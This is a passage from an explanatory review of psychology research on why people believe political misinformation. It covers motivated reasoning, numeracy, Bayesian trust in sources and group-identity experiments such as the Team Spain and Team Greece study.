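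| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (223 of 298, or 75%) than of the cities without it (107 of 128, or 84%). Readers have to compare proportions to see this, because the table has more than twice as many cities with gun control as without. If they notice only that crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, or that 223 is more than 107, gun control seems to increase crime. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the same figures supported the opposite conclusion.

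Kahan and colleagues had measured each participant's numeracy, meaning skill with quantitative information and the disposition to use it. Numerate participants did much better than others on the skin-cream problem, but on the gun-control problem they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate Democrats and Republicans therefore disagreed most about what the same kind of table showed. The researchers concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. Presumably they do the harder calculation only when they dislike the easy answer.

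The experiment is a cleaner test than a headline task in one respect, because the table contains everything participants need to find the correct answer and they don't have to rely on background beliefs. However, the result has not replicated well. Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to replicate it. *Key Insight* (2017), a post on the blog of Kahan's own Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their replication was convincing. Kahan and Peters also argued that such failures might come from small convenience samples that did not represent ordinary Americans.

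Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to meet that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation as topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy just as much for unwelcome answers as for welcome ones.

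The results for gun control, the original topic, if anything pointed the other way. A welcome answer raised accuracy by about 19 points among less numerate participants and changed it by about 2 among more numerate ones, but this difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that was not reliable either.

Stagnaro and colleagues list one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. The failures include Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Researchers disagree about how to classify some studies, and one preregistered replication that Stagnaro and colleagues call mixed is counted as a failure elsewhere. Rand, one of those colleagues, is also a main proponent of the classical account, so he is not a neutral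 judge. But *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) describes similarly inconsistent results. Numeracy increased attitude-consistent judgment in some studies, reduced it in others and made no difference in others still.

The studies of news headlines are also mixed, though they lean against Kahan. Pennycook and Rand found no sign that reflective people are more likely to believe false headlines that suit their politics, and giving people time to think did not widen the partisan gap. But the 2022 experiment found a slightly larger partisan bias among reflective participants when they had unlimited time, and a later meta-analysis by some of the same researchers found a similarly small interaction. If reflection does make people more partisan, the effect is too small and inconsistent to explain why people believe disinformation.

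Partisan bias still appeared in the failed replications. The 9.3-point advantage for welcome answers was the same at every level of numeracy, and it fell only to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for participants' prior beliefs about the policy. They accept that some kind of motivated processing is at work, but reject the idea that more able people do more of it.

### Which traits go with partisan bias?

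If reflection neither causes nor reduces partisan bias, some other trait might explain why some people are more biased than others. Hubeny and colleagues examined 15 traits in their two studies of political headlines and vaccine claims, and expected ten to be related to bias. Some of these predictions came from motivated reasoning. For example, people who have a strong need to belong, or who identify strongly with like-minded others, should be more protective of their side. Other predictions came from the idea that bias reflects strong prior beliefs, so it should be weaker in people who readily admit they might be wrong.

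The table shows correlations for some of the most relevant traits. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. Conspiracy mentality is a general tendency to suspect secret plots. An asterisk marks a correlation that was statistically significant in that study.

| | Discernment, politics | Discernment, vaccines | Partisan bias, politics | Partisan bias, vaccines |
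|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30* | 0.32* | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28* | 0.37* | 0.13* | −0.12 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.14* | −0.48* | 0.01 | 0.26* |
| Need to belong | −0.13* | 0.12 | −0.13* | −0.16* |
| Identification with like-minded people | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Reflection and open-mindedness were associated with better discernment on both topics, while conspiracy mentality and a tendency to find depth in randomly generated sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", were associated with worse discernment. Hubeny and colleagues found that these four traits overlap a great deal, and that what they have in common accounts for most of their power to predict discernment. The reflection test may therefore measure a broader open-mindedness as well as the habit of checking answers.

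The results in the right-hand columns are much less consistent. Open-minded people were slightly more biased about politics, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for party. The need to belong was the only trait in the table significantly linked to bias on both topics, and the link ran in the opposite direction to the one they had predicted. It also lost significance after they controlled for party or vaccine attitudes.

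People's bias scores were fairly consistent from one set of items to another, so poor measurement is not an obvious explanation. Samples of fewer than 300 people could easily miss correlations of around 0.1, so some of these traits may have small effects. Hubeny and colleagues raise another possibility, that a person's bias depends on the topic. Someone whose strong loyalty affects how they judge claims about vaccines may have no such loyalty about taxation. This would fit the sociopolitical account, which explains bias by a person's relation to an issue and the groups involved in it. These studies do not test that explanation because each participant judged claims about only one topic.

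### Objections and replies

Correlations with reflection can show who makes more mistakes, but not which falsehoods they come to believe. A careless Democrat and a careless Republican may get the same score on the reflection test and still believe different stories. Pennycook and Rand can reply that falsehoods differ in plausibility as well as in politics. For each of the 44 political headlines in their two studies, they calculated how reflection scores were related to belief, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters. Reflective people were more doubtful about implausible headlines and readier to believe plausible ones, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.82 between a headline's plausibility and the effect of reflection. The party a headline favoured made no reliable difference, although a second analysis found a small partisan effect among Trump supporters.

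This helps explain why reflection works against most fake news, since stories invented to spread online tend to be far-fetched. But the plausibility ratings came from supporters of the same candidate, so a headline counted as plausible for Trump supporters if Trump supporters in the earlier sample had found it plausible. The analysis therefore shows that reflective partisans follow their own side's sense of what is plausible more closely than unreflective ones do. It cannot show where that sense comes from, which is what needs explaining on the sociopolitical account.

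The rationalist reply to Rabb's QAnon example, that research is not the same as reflection, has some backing. Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023), in *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, reviewed 87 articles and concluded that analytic thinking protects people against fake news only when they use it to find out whether something is true. People can also use it to find support for a conclusion or to win an argument. Kwek and colleagues add that emotions and other distractions can prevent analysis from starting or interfere with it once it is under way, and that researchers should not yet dismiss motivated reasoning.

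The reply could easily become circular, because if only thinking that reaches the truth counts as proper reflection, no amount of misguided research could be evidence against the account. The reflection test avoids this because researchers score it separately from beliefs about news. The results for conspiracy mentality also give the reply some support, since people who tend to suspect plots were worse at telling true claims from false ones and tended to be less reflective and open-minded. But none of these studies reports how much participants had read about the topic, so they cannot show whether a dedicated amateur researcher is typical of that group.

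Kahan suggested to Pennycook and Rand that the accuracy question may also have shaped their results by making people more careful than usual. Other research has found that political and religious differences shrink greatly when people answer questions about scientific facts instead of their personal beliefs. Pennycook and Rand accept that a question about belief might weaken the link with reflection or even reverse it. Kahan has also objected that few participants in these studies believe the fake headlines, so the samples may lack the most susceptible people. Bago and colleagues suggest using social media advertisements to recruit people who have shared misinformation.

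Pennycook and Rand's explanation of the climate-change findings may point to the most important limit on their account. They suggest that reflective partisans disagree about global warming because even very thoughtful people lack the training to assess the science, so thinking harder doesn't lead them towards the right answer. The same applies to many political claims. Someone who read in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction could not have checked this by reflecting. They had to decide whether to believe the government and the newspapers that repeated its claims.

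## Prior beliefs and trust in sources

Readers who can't check a claim themselves have to judge whoever is making it. Two people who want only the truth but judge a source differently can read the same report and disagree more than they did before.

### How one report can divide two readers

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

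odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the outlet would report the claim if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would report the claim if the claim were false. The report is evidence for the claim if the ratio is above 1, is evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and doesn't change how likely the claim is if the ratio is exactly 1.

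Suppose Anna and Ben both give a claim a 30% chance of being true, or odds of 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. Anna thinks the outlet is four times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. Her odds rise to 0.43 × 4 = 1.71, a probability of about 63%. Ben thinks the outlet is half as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false, perhaps because he believes the owners publish smears and bury real scandals. His odds fall to 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.21, a probability of about 18%. They started with the same estimate, but after one report they are about 45 points apart. If the outlet published two more reports and both readers treated each as independent evidence, Anna would reach 96% and Ben 5%.

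People can have reasons for a ratio like Ben's, even though it looks perverse. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) consider someone who overhears a knowledgeable speaker addressing an audience whose interests oppose the listener's. The listener may sensibly conclude the opposite of what the speaker recommends. This could explain why, in one experiment, some messages in favour of climate action made Republicans less supportive of it. More often, distrust probably means a ratio close to 1, so the report has little or no effect.

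Readers can also reach the same doubt by different routes:

| Reader | Chance before | Likelihood ratio | Chance after | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 30% | 0.5 | 18% | Has long distrusted the outlet |
| Clara | 5% | 4 | 17% | Trusts the outlet but found the claim far-fetched |
| Dan | 30% | 0.5 | 18% | Trusted the outlet until it embarrassed his party |

A survey of final beliefs cannot distinguish these three people. Surveying them before and after the report would identify Clara, who moved towards the claim. It would not distinguish Dan, who is doing what Kahan's theory describes, from Ben, because they give the same answers both times.

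### Telling priors from motives

Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem. It matters in practice because Ben needs a source he finds credible, while Dan would probably find fault with any source that gave the same information.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experimental designs often fail to isolate the effect of political motivation. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its result suits the participant's politics. In "party cues", they vary which party endorses the same information. Researchers tend to attribute any difference in responses to political motivation. That conclusion holds only if the manipulation changes nothing else that affects people's reasoning, a condition known as excludability,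 which Tappin and colleagues say these designs often violate.

Kahan's 2013 study of reflection, for example, used outcome switching. He told participants that the Cognitive Reflection Test measured open-mindedness. Some then read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others read that climate sceptics do. Left-leaning participants thought the test more valid when people who accept climate change scored higher, and right-leaning participants when sceptics did. *Bayesian or biased?* (2020) points out that switching the result also changes how well it fits what participants already believe. A liberal who has heard many bad arguments from climate sceptics has some reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do best, just as a teacher might doubt a maths exam on which her weakest pupils came top.

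People can reasonably use their existing beliefs to judge a source. Suppose a reader thinks an unfamiliar expert is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. The expert then endorses a claim that the reader thinks has a 10% chance of being true. A good expert would endorse such a claim 18% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time, so the reader should lower the chance that the expert is good from 50% to about 26%. A reader who had given the claim a 90% chance should instead raise it to about 62%. In a 2011 experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, participants were more likely to regard a scientist as an expert if the scientist's view matched the one common in their cultural group. Kahan attributes this to people protecting their identity, but the calculation gives the same pattern without that motive.

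On the Cultural Cognition Project blog, Kahan argues that the two explanations lead to different predictions about new issues. People have no meaningful prior beliefs about something they have never heard of, he reasons, so if partisans still divide over the evidence, prior beliefs cannot be the reason. The test is fair in principle, but in practice people with no view on the issue may still have views on the company, agency or university telling them about it.

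How people rate evidence can also be a poor guide to what they learn from it. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read that heavy coffee drinking was linked to a disease in women. These women criticised the research more than other participants did, but still raised their estimates of their own risk considerably.

To avoid these problems, Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times out of three. The likelihood ratio for TRUE was therefore 2, so someone who had said 60% should have moved to 75%. When participants later rated the statements again, those with higher reflection scores were generally closer to the Bayesian answer. They moved more than other participants on news that suited their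 party and less on news that did not, which resembles Kahan's prediction but brought them nearer to the Bayesian answer. The less reflective participants had moved too little on welcome news and too much on unwelcome news.

The weakness of the design is that it tells participants how often the source is accurate (two times in three), which newspaper readers never know. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe a design by Thaler that leaves people to judge the source. Participants first give a figure that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A message then tells them that the truth is higher or lower. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message gives them reason to trust the source more or less. Participants nevertheless tended to trust messages that moved them towards the conclusion they preferred.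 This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the usual experiments, because prior beliefs cannot explain it.

Little and Nunnari designed a test to work with ordinary political information. Bayesian updating works by multiplication, so a Bayesian should reach the same belief whether she sees an endorsement before or after the arguments. But if an endorsement makes people defensive, it should matter more when it comes first, because it can then affect how they read everything else. The experiment used real US ballot propositions and varied which party's supporters and opponents participants saw. Endorsements from the participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour, but the order made no difference.

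In their second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if assigned to argue for it than against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. The result suggests that people read selectively when they expect to have to defend a position. The lack of an order effect for party endorsements is less conclusive than it seems, because all the propositions had support and opposition in both parties. An endorsement might well make people more defensive on issues that divide the parties, such as abortion or gun control.

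An older experiment on an American energy law also suggests that people don't use party endorsements only as information. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook found that people backed the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. When the researchers told participants that they would have to justify their position, the endorsements no longer affected it. People who used the endorsements only as information should still have relied on them when they wanted to be accurate. But as Druckman and McGrath note, this was a single policy with explicit instructions, and some participants may have been expressing support for their party without changing their minds.

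Two recent studies make party influence look more like a response to missing information. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) ran two large experiments on when party cues sway opinion. They found that giving people information about the policy weakened the cues' influence, but getting them to think harder did not. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. Motives clearly can distort judgment, but a difference between partisans is not enough to show that motives have done so. Researchers have also assigned people to teams at random, which gives them a side they have no prior knowledge about.

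### Trusting one's own side

If party endorsements work as information, people must have some reason to think their own side is better informed. In *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*, Van Doorn (2024) argues that shared partisanship can be a sign of the two qualities people look for in a source, competence (being likely to have the facts) and benevolence (being unlikely to mislead them).

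The argument about competence is strongest for policy questions. Whether a government should subsidise prescription drugs depends partly on what a health system is for. A voter who cannot follow the economics may reasonably listen to an expert who shares her view of that purpose, since the expert's proposals are more likely to serve it. People in similar social positions also know things that outsiders don't. A legislator from a working-class district may understand problems there that a colleague with better credentials has never encountered.

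Van Doorn argues that shared values can help even with plain facts, where their relevance is less obvious, because values affect how much evidence a person demands before asserting something. Someone from a town that depends on a threatened industry may suspect that a climate scientist who has never thought about such towns is too quick to call the evidence sufficient. That might justify trusting the scientist a little less, but not ignoring her, and certainly not Ben's ratio of one half.

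As for benevolence, people in the same group tend to share interests, so they have less reason to deceive one another. Opponents have the most to gain from misleading people on polarised questions. Van Doorn therefore draws the odd conclusion that the more polarised the topic, the more sense it makes for a truth-seeker to discount the other side.

Other philosophers have objected to this. Alex Worsnip points out that politicians and commentators exploit their own supporters too. Boyd Millar argues that public statements reach friends and opponents alike, so a speaker who misleads opponents also risks losing credibility with supporters. Van Doorn largely concedes these objections and bases the argument on competence instead.

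Elise Woodard's more basic objection is that trusting people who share one's values makes sense only if the values came before the trust, and often they seem not to. Matthew Levendusky studied people whose party and policy views no longer matched. Of the changes that resolved the mismatch, 53% were changes of policy view and only 28% were changes of party. Van Doorn answers that voters may be learning from leaders who know more than they do. They may be, but a dishonest leader benefits when voters assume that leaders know more.

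People also trust their own side more on questions where politics has no obvious relevance. Marks and colleagues found that learning about other people's politics made participants worse at recognising who was good at classifying unfamiliar shapes, and at making use of that skill. Van Doorn suggests that participants may have thought co-partisans more likely to take a trivial experiment seriously. This is possible, but it sounds like an explanation invented to save the theory.

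The strongest evidence for van Doorn's view is that party influence has limits. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand gave Trump and Biden voters persuasive messages about policy. The messages changed voters' opinions by about the same amount even when the voters knew that their party's leader took the opposite view. In a study by Fowler and Howell, partisans even moved towards positions held by the other party's leader. Neither result fits the idea that loyalty simply overrides evidence. But both studies concern opinions about policy, and people may treat factual claims differently.

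### Where the trust comes from

Bayes' rule specifies how Anna and Ben should update given their likelihood ratios, but not what those ratios should be. They disagree only because Anna's ratio is 4 and Ben's is 0.5. If each had grown up trusting what the other trusts, Anna would put the probability of the claim at 18% and Ben would put it at 63%.

A sociopolitical theorist can therefore accept all the arithmetic and still say it leaves out the cause. People learn much of their trust from others. Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, review research indicating that a person's general readiness to trust develops over years, through education and the opinions of relatives, teachers and friends. They also cite work linking perceptions of media bias to a feeling that one's group is losing status.

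Organised interests can also influence trust. Druckman and McGrath explain that once scientific findings have consequences for regulation, the companies and politicians affected gain from portraying scientists as either neutral or chasing funding, depending on whether the findings suit them. People's trust in scientists will then depend on which portrayal they mostly hear. A campaign can persuade people that climate scientists are motivated by grant money without saying anything false about the climate, and those people will then be less inclined to believe what the scientists publish.

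Most people also rely on chains of people they believe are in touch with experts. Van Doorn, drawing on the philosopher Neil Levy, imagines a conservative who rejects climate science because everyone she trusts rejects it and because she assumes their views originated with someone qualified. Her mistake comes from having the wrong network rather than from trying to fit in, and she would have trouble discovering this from inside the network. Rabb similarly describes the disinformed as reasoning soundly from a manipulated worldview.

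A rationalist could reply that trust in a source is itself a belief, and that people can be careless about it. If Ben formed his opinion of the newspaper from a friend's remark and never looked at its track record, he has failed to reflect in the way Pennycook and Rand describe, even if his later arithmetic was correct. This reply is reasonable, but to check the record Ben needs to know which of the newspaper's past stories were true, and for that he will turn to sources he already trusts. As with the unfamiliar expert, he will also trust the newspaper less if it published stories he found unlikely.

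It is uncertain how much of the difference in trust comes from deliberate campaigns. Some of it must come from the conduct of the sources, since news organisations and governments sometimes mislead people. Researchers also struggle to separate the effects of people's traits from the effects of the information they encounter. American conservatives believe more misinformation than liberals in many studies, but *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* leaves open whether conservatives are psychologically more vulnerable or misinformation targets them more heavily.

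On the Bayesian account, almost any response to a report is rational for someone with a suitable likelihood ratio, so researchers can't explain a response by inferring the ratio from it. They need to measure trust in the source separately, before people see the claim.

### When readers see the source

Source names clearly matter when the content gives people little basis for judging it. In a study by Hanel and colleagues, people largely agreed about a set of aphorisms until the researchers attributed them to the Bible or to particular politicians. Atheists then liked the supposed Bible verses less and Christians liked them more. Similarly, party supporters liked aphorisms more when they were attributed to their own party's politicians and less when they were attributed to opponents.

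The results are less consistent for news. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024) varied a source's political leaning and credibility. A source on the reader's own side increased belief in misinformation only if it was also highly credible. A source on the other side had no effect compared with showing no source. This fits van Doorn's view that people look for competence as well as good intentions, and counts against the idea that people believe whatever their own side tells them. But an experiment by Clayton and colleagues with almost 4,000 participants, described in *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, found that labelling a report as coming from a left- or right-leaning mainstream outlet had no detectable effect on belief in a false statement in it.

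Readers may respond differently when a story clashes with its outlet's political leaning. Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe studied this in *Partisanship and its effects on metacognitive effort, agreement, and misinformation detection* (*Communication Research Reports*). Petrova (2026), in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims*, describes their two experiments, one with students and one with adults from across the United States. Participants chose an outlet from a list labelled by political leaning, then read a randomly assigned liberal or conservative story about mask mandates or critical race theory, so some stories clashed with the outlet's usual line. All the stories contained false claims. Partisans who read a clashing story reported more mental effort, rated the story as less accurate and agreed with it less.

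Jackson and Hoewe conclude that surprise makes readers more careful, but their results allow a simpler explanation. Partisans tend to choose outlets on their own side, so for most of them a story that clashed with their expectations also argued against their politics. They may have rejected it for that reason. The measure of effort is also doubtful because it used questions about whether the story was surprising and whether it matched expectations. Every story contained falsehoods, so the results could also reflect surprised readers becoming more sceptical of everything.

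A Bayesian might even have predicted the opposite, that readers would find a partisan outlet most convincing when it goes against its own interests. Suppose the outlet prints 60% of the true stories that help its side and 40% of the false ones, but only 20% of the true stories that hurt its side and 2% of the false ones. Publication then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for a helpful story and 10 for a damaging one. Afrouzi and colleagues found something like this with politicians, whose identity made a message more persuasive only when a party leader spoke against the party line to the party's own members.

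Platforms have often tried to help readers by making sources more visible. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested this with 24 political headlines, half of them false. In the experiment, 562 Americans saw the headlines with no source, with the web address in small grey type as on Facebook, or with a large banner carrying the publisher's logo. The source made no significant difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones. A repeat with 1,845 participants compared the banner with the grey type and found no difference either.

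An average can hide opposite reactions. In the worked example, the report raises Anna and Ben's average belief only from 30% to about 40%, because Anna's rises by 33 points while Ben's falls by 12. Dias and colleagues looked for such a split between Trump and Clinton supporters and did not find one. The banner didn't help either group, and it had no effect even on a true headline from Fox News, which Trump supporters trusted and Clinton supporters did not. That was only one headline, so it is weak evidence about partisan outlets in general.

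Their explanation is that readers can already tell roughly what kind of outlet a headline comes from. They asked one group how much they trusted various outlets and another how accurate the headlines seemed without a source. The correlation between trust and plausibility was 0.73 for the original 24 headlines. For a broader set of 600 headlines from 60 outlets, it was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. Readers therefore learn little they hadn't already guessed when they see that a far-fetched headline comes from a distrusted website.

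Naming the publisher should therefore matter when readers' trust in it doesn't match the headline's plausibility, and a further experiment with 2,007 people confirmed this. Naming a distrusted publisher reduced belief in its plausible headlines, while naming a mainstream one increased belief in its implausible headlines. When Song and colleagues showed stories based on false narratives to about 1,600 people in Spain and Britain without naming an outlet, trust in the stories still varied with the topic, the story's stance and the reader's ideology.

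Mismatches are where a source label could help, but it may also do harm there. Dias and colleagues fact-checked 120 headlines that participants had found plausible, all from hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. They judged 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false, and could not settle the other 21. Readers who doubted these headlines because of the publisher would have rejected more true headlines than false ones.

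## Group identity and the motive to believe

Differences in prior beliefs and trust can produce most of the partisan patterns in headline experiments. To show that people also believe what they want to be true, researchers therefore need results that prior beliefs cannot explain equally well.

### The identity model

The psychologists Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira proposed the best-known theory of this kind in a 2018 article, *The Partisan Brain*. They argue that people want accurate beliefs, but also want to belong to a group, to have status in it and to think well of it. A belief can serve one of these goals while working against another. If a Democrat accepts a true report that a Democratic governor took bribes, her beliefs become more accurate, but she has to think worse of her own side and may irritate her friends. She will accept the report if accuracy matters more to her at that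 moment than the other goals do. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* similarly states that people can come to believe misinformation when they value their identity more than accuracy.

The identity model is close to Kahan's theory, but Kahan also expects the most capable reasoners to be the most partisan. The identity model doesn't depend on that, so the failed replications of his numeracy experiment do little to weaken it. It implies that people's beliefs should shift when they come to care more or less about accuracy or about their group. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports two survey experiments in which both welcome and unwelcome information persuaded partisans, but they became more dismissive of unwelcome information when the researcher first made them feel hostile.

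Van Bavel and colleagues have since extended the model. In *Political Psychology in the Digital (Mis)information Age*, Van Bavel, Harris and colleagues (2021) combined it with cognitive and political risk factors to explain why people share misinformation as well as why they believe it. In *Updating the identity-based model of belief*, Van Bavel, Rathje and colleagues (2024) argue that identity goals can override accuracy goals, so that people's beliefs follow their party instead of the facts.

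The model fits easily with the idea of an acceptance threshold. Someone who wants to avoid the worse of two mistakes should call a claim true when

probability it is true / probability it is false > cost of wrongly accepting it / cost of wrongly rejecting it

The partisan in the earlier example called congenial claims true once they seemed about 41% likely, and uncongenial claims only once they seemed about 59% likely. Someone would behave like this if they minded wrongly rejecting a congenial claim about 1.4 times as much as wrongly accepting one, and felt the reverse about uncongenial claims. But someone who minded both mistakes equally would give the same answers if they assumed 59% of congenial claims and 41% of uncongenial ones were true. Researchers can tell these two people apart only by changing what people want while leaving what they know alone, or the other way round.

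People may favour a story for several political reasons. *Identity concerns drive belief* (Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel, 2023) compares three: the story supports the reader's values, it fits the reader's stereotypes, or it makes the reader's party look good or the other party look bad. These reasons can conflict. If a Democrat reads that a Republican senator has quietly paid for migrants' medical care, the story suits her values but makes the other party look good. Pereira and colleagues favour the third explanation, party identity.

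### How strong is partisan bias?

In *The Psychology of Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand wrote that recent evidence contradicted the common view that people fall for fake news because of partisanship and politically motivated reasoning. Gawronski replied in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News* that their own figures, pooled from 14 studies with 15,442 participants, showed otherwise. On a standardised scale, a headline's fit with the participant's politics had an effect of about 0.70 on belief, while reflection had an effect of about 0.45 on discernment. As in their earlier work, Pennycook and Rand had looked for partisan bias in discernment rather than in overall belief.

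His comparison of the two numbers is a bit misleading, since one concerns differences between headlines and the other differences between people. But he is right that the bias shows up in overall belief. He also accepted Pennycook and Rand's point that something other than motivated reasoning may explain why people believe congenial news more. The two sides didn't really disagree about the data. Nautilus' *Don't Give Up on Facts*, which is sympathetic to Pennycook and Rand, calls it uncontroversial that people are more likely to believe news that supports their political views.

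The pattern extends beyond American headlines. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, the registered report mentioned earlier, tested 1,353 supporters of Argentina's two main political coalitions. They judged 30 statements by politicians, half of them false according to the fact-checking organisation Chequeado. Political congeniality had a large effect on belief (0.66). If half the participants would accept a statement of average congeniality, about 75% would accept one a standard deviation more congenial, and about 25% would accept one a standard deviation less congenial. In an exploratory analysis, participants were also slightly better at telling true statements from false ones when the statements were congenial (an effect on discernment of 0.08).

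Reflection had no reliable effect on discernment in Argentina, which is a problem for the classical account. The researchers mistakenly used a three-item reflection test instead of the planned six-item version, so they may have missed a small effect. Or reflective participants in earlier studies may have done well partly by paying attention to outlet names, which the Argentine participants didn't see.

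Gawronski and colleagues tested this possibility in the second of four experiments, which involved a total of 2,423 Americans. They showed 730 people headlines without sources and told them either to give their first reaction within seven seconds or to take their time. Among those judging truth, those who took their time were slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones, so reflection can help even without outlet names. Reflection did not detectably reduce partisan bias.

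The third experiment tested two explanations for the bias. The 751 participants ranked 11 values and qualities, such as a sense of humour and relationships with friends, and wrote for five minutes about their favourite. Half explained why it mattered, and half described a time when they had failed to live up to it. If partisan bias protects people's good opinion of themselves, those who recalled a failure should have been more biased. If it comes from confidence in prior beliefs, those who affirmed a value should have been more biased, because the exercise made them surer of their views. The writing changed both how participants felt about themselves and how confident they were, but partisan bias was practically the same in the two groups.

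Two opposite effects might have cancelled out. In an exploratory analysis of the people who judged truth, the more confident ones were more biased, while those who felt better about themselves were slightly less biased, though the second result was not statistically reliable. In the first experiment, people who thought they were good at spotting made-up news were better at it but also more biased. Gawronski told PsyPost at the time that the bias seemed to come from "overconfidence and a failure to recognize the limits of one's knowledge".

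Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* also reports that the people most confident that their own side was unbiased were the most biased. This is a correlation, so it leaves open whether confidence causes the bias. Experiments have given little support to the idea that people reject unwelcome facts to avoid feeling bad. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, describes another study, in which strategies for managing emotions did not make partisans any less likely to reject political fact-checks.

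In Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment, 569 people decided which headlines they would share, and half of them first had to say whether each one was true. Answering that question made them only slightly better at sharing true headlines rather than false ones. It reduced partisan bias in sharing more, which the researchers had not predicted. The bias fell mainly because people became more reluctant to share headlines that favored their own side. Their judgments of truth were still strongly partisan, so the result applies to sharing rather than belief.

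Gawronski and colleagues also used each person's answers to half of the headlines to predict which falsehoods they would accept in the other half. Partisan bias was a stronger and more consistent predictor than discernment. Biased people believed more falsehoods that suited their politics and fewer that conflicted with their politics.

These two tendencies largely offset each other in the total number of falsehoods accepted. The partisan in the worked example accepts seven falsehoods out of 20, five of them congenial. Someone with the same discernment and no bias would accept 6.7 on average, split evenly between the two sides. Partisan bias therefore affects which falsehoods people believe more than how many, as long as they see equal numbers from each side. If 18 of the 20 falsehoods in a feed were congenial, the same partisan would accept about nine.

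### Team Spain and Team Greece

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, separated loyalty from knowledge by randomly assigning people to sides in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test that supposedly determined whether they joined Team Spain, Team Greece or no team.

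Participants then judged whether a series of statements were true. Some favoured Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favoured Greece. They set a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their own team than for those that favoured the other.

Because people were assigned to teams at random, the two teams should on average have read the same news, trusted the same people and known equally little about Spanish and Greek Nobel laureates. The researchers found no difference in their prior knowledge. Differences in prior learning therefore cannot explain the result, though they can explain almost any difference between Democrats and Republicans. The experiment shows that belonging to a group, even one joined minutes earlier, can change how readily a person accepts a factual claim.

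The same research group had found no clear sign of a motive in 2023, but that experiment changed how people felt about themselves, while the later one changed which side they were on. A person may want her side to come out well without needing to repair her self-esteem.

A Bayesian could still object to the sham test. A participant who thinks well of herself and has just been told that her personality matches Spain might infer that Spain is better than she had thought. That would be a poor inference, but not motivated reasoning. Assigning the teams by a coin toss that participants can see would answer this objection.

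It's also unclear how much of the partisan bias in politics comes from the same source. People hold party identities for decades and often share them with family and friends, so the motive could be much stronger than it was for Team Spain. But people also bring prior beliefs and trusted sources to political claims, and these might account for most of the gap between partisans. Because of these differences, researchers can't simply subtract the team effect from the political one. Psychologists have long known that people favour groups to which an experimenter has assigned them arbitrarily. It is less certain whether this has much to do with loyalty to real groups, which was one of the main questions in a large study by Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024).

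The experiment's result fits better with a simple wish to think well of one's own group than with the motive Kahan stresses, which is to avoid damaging friendships by disagreeing. People don't lose friends for doubting that Spain has more Nobel laureates than Greece. In politics, the fear of losing friends might add to the wish to think well of one's group.

A lower threshold also doesn't show whether people believe the answers they give. Someone who knows nothing about Nobel Prizes might choose the answer that flatters her team because it's fun, or because she thinks a team member is supposed to.

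### Do partisans mean what they say?

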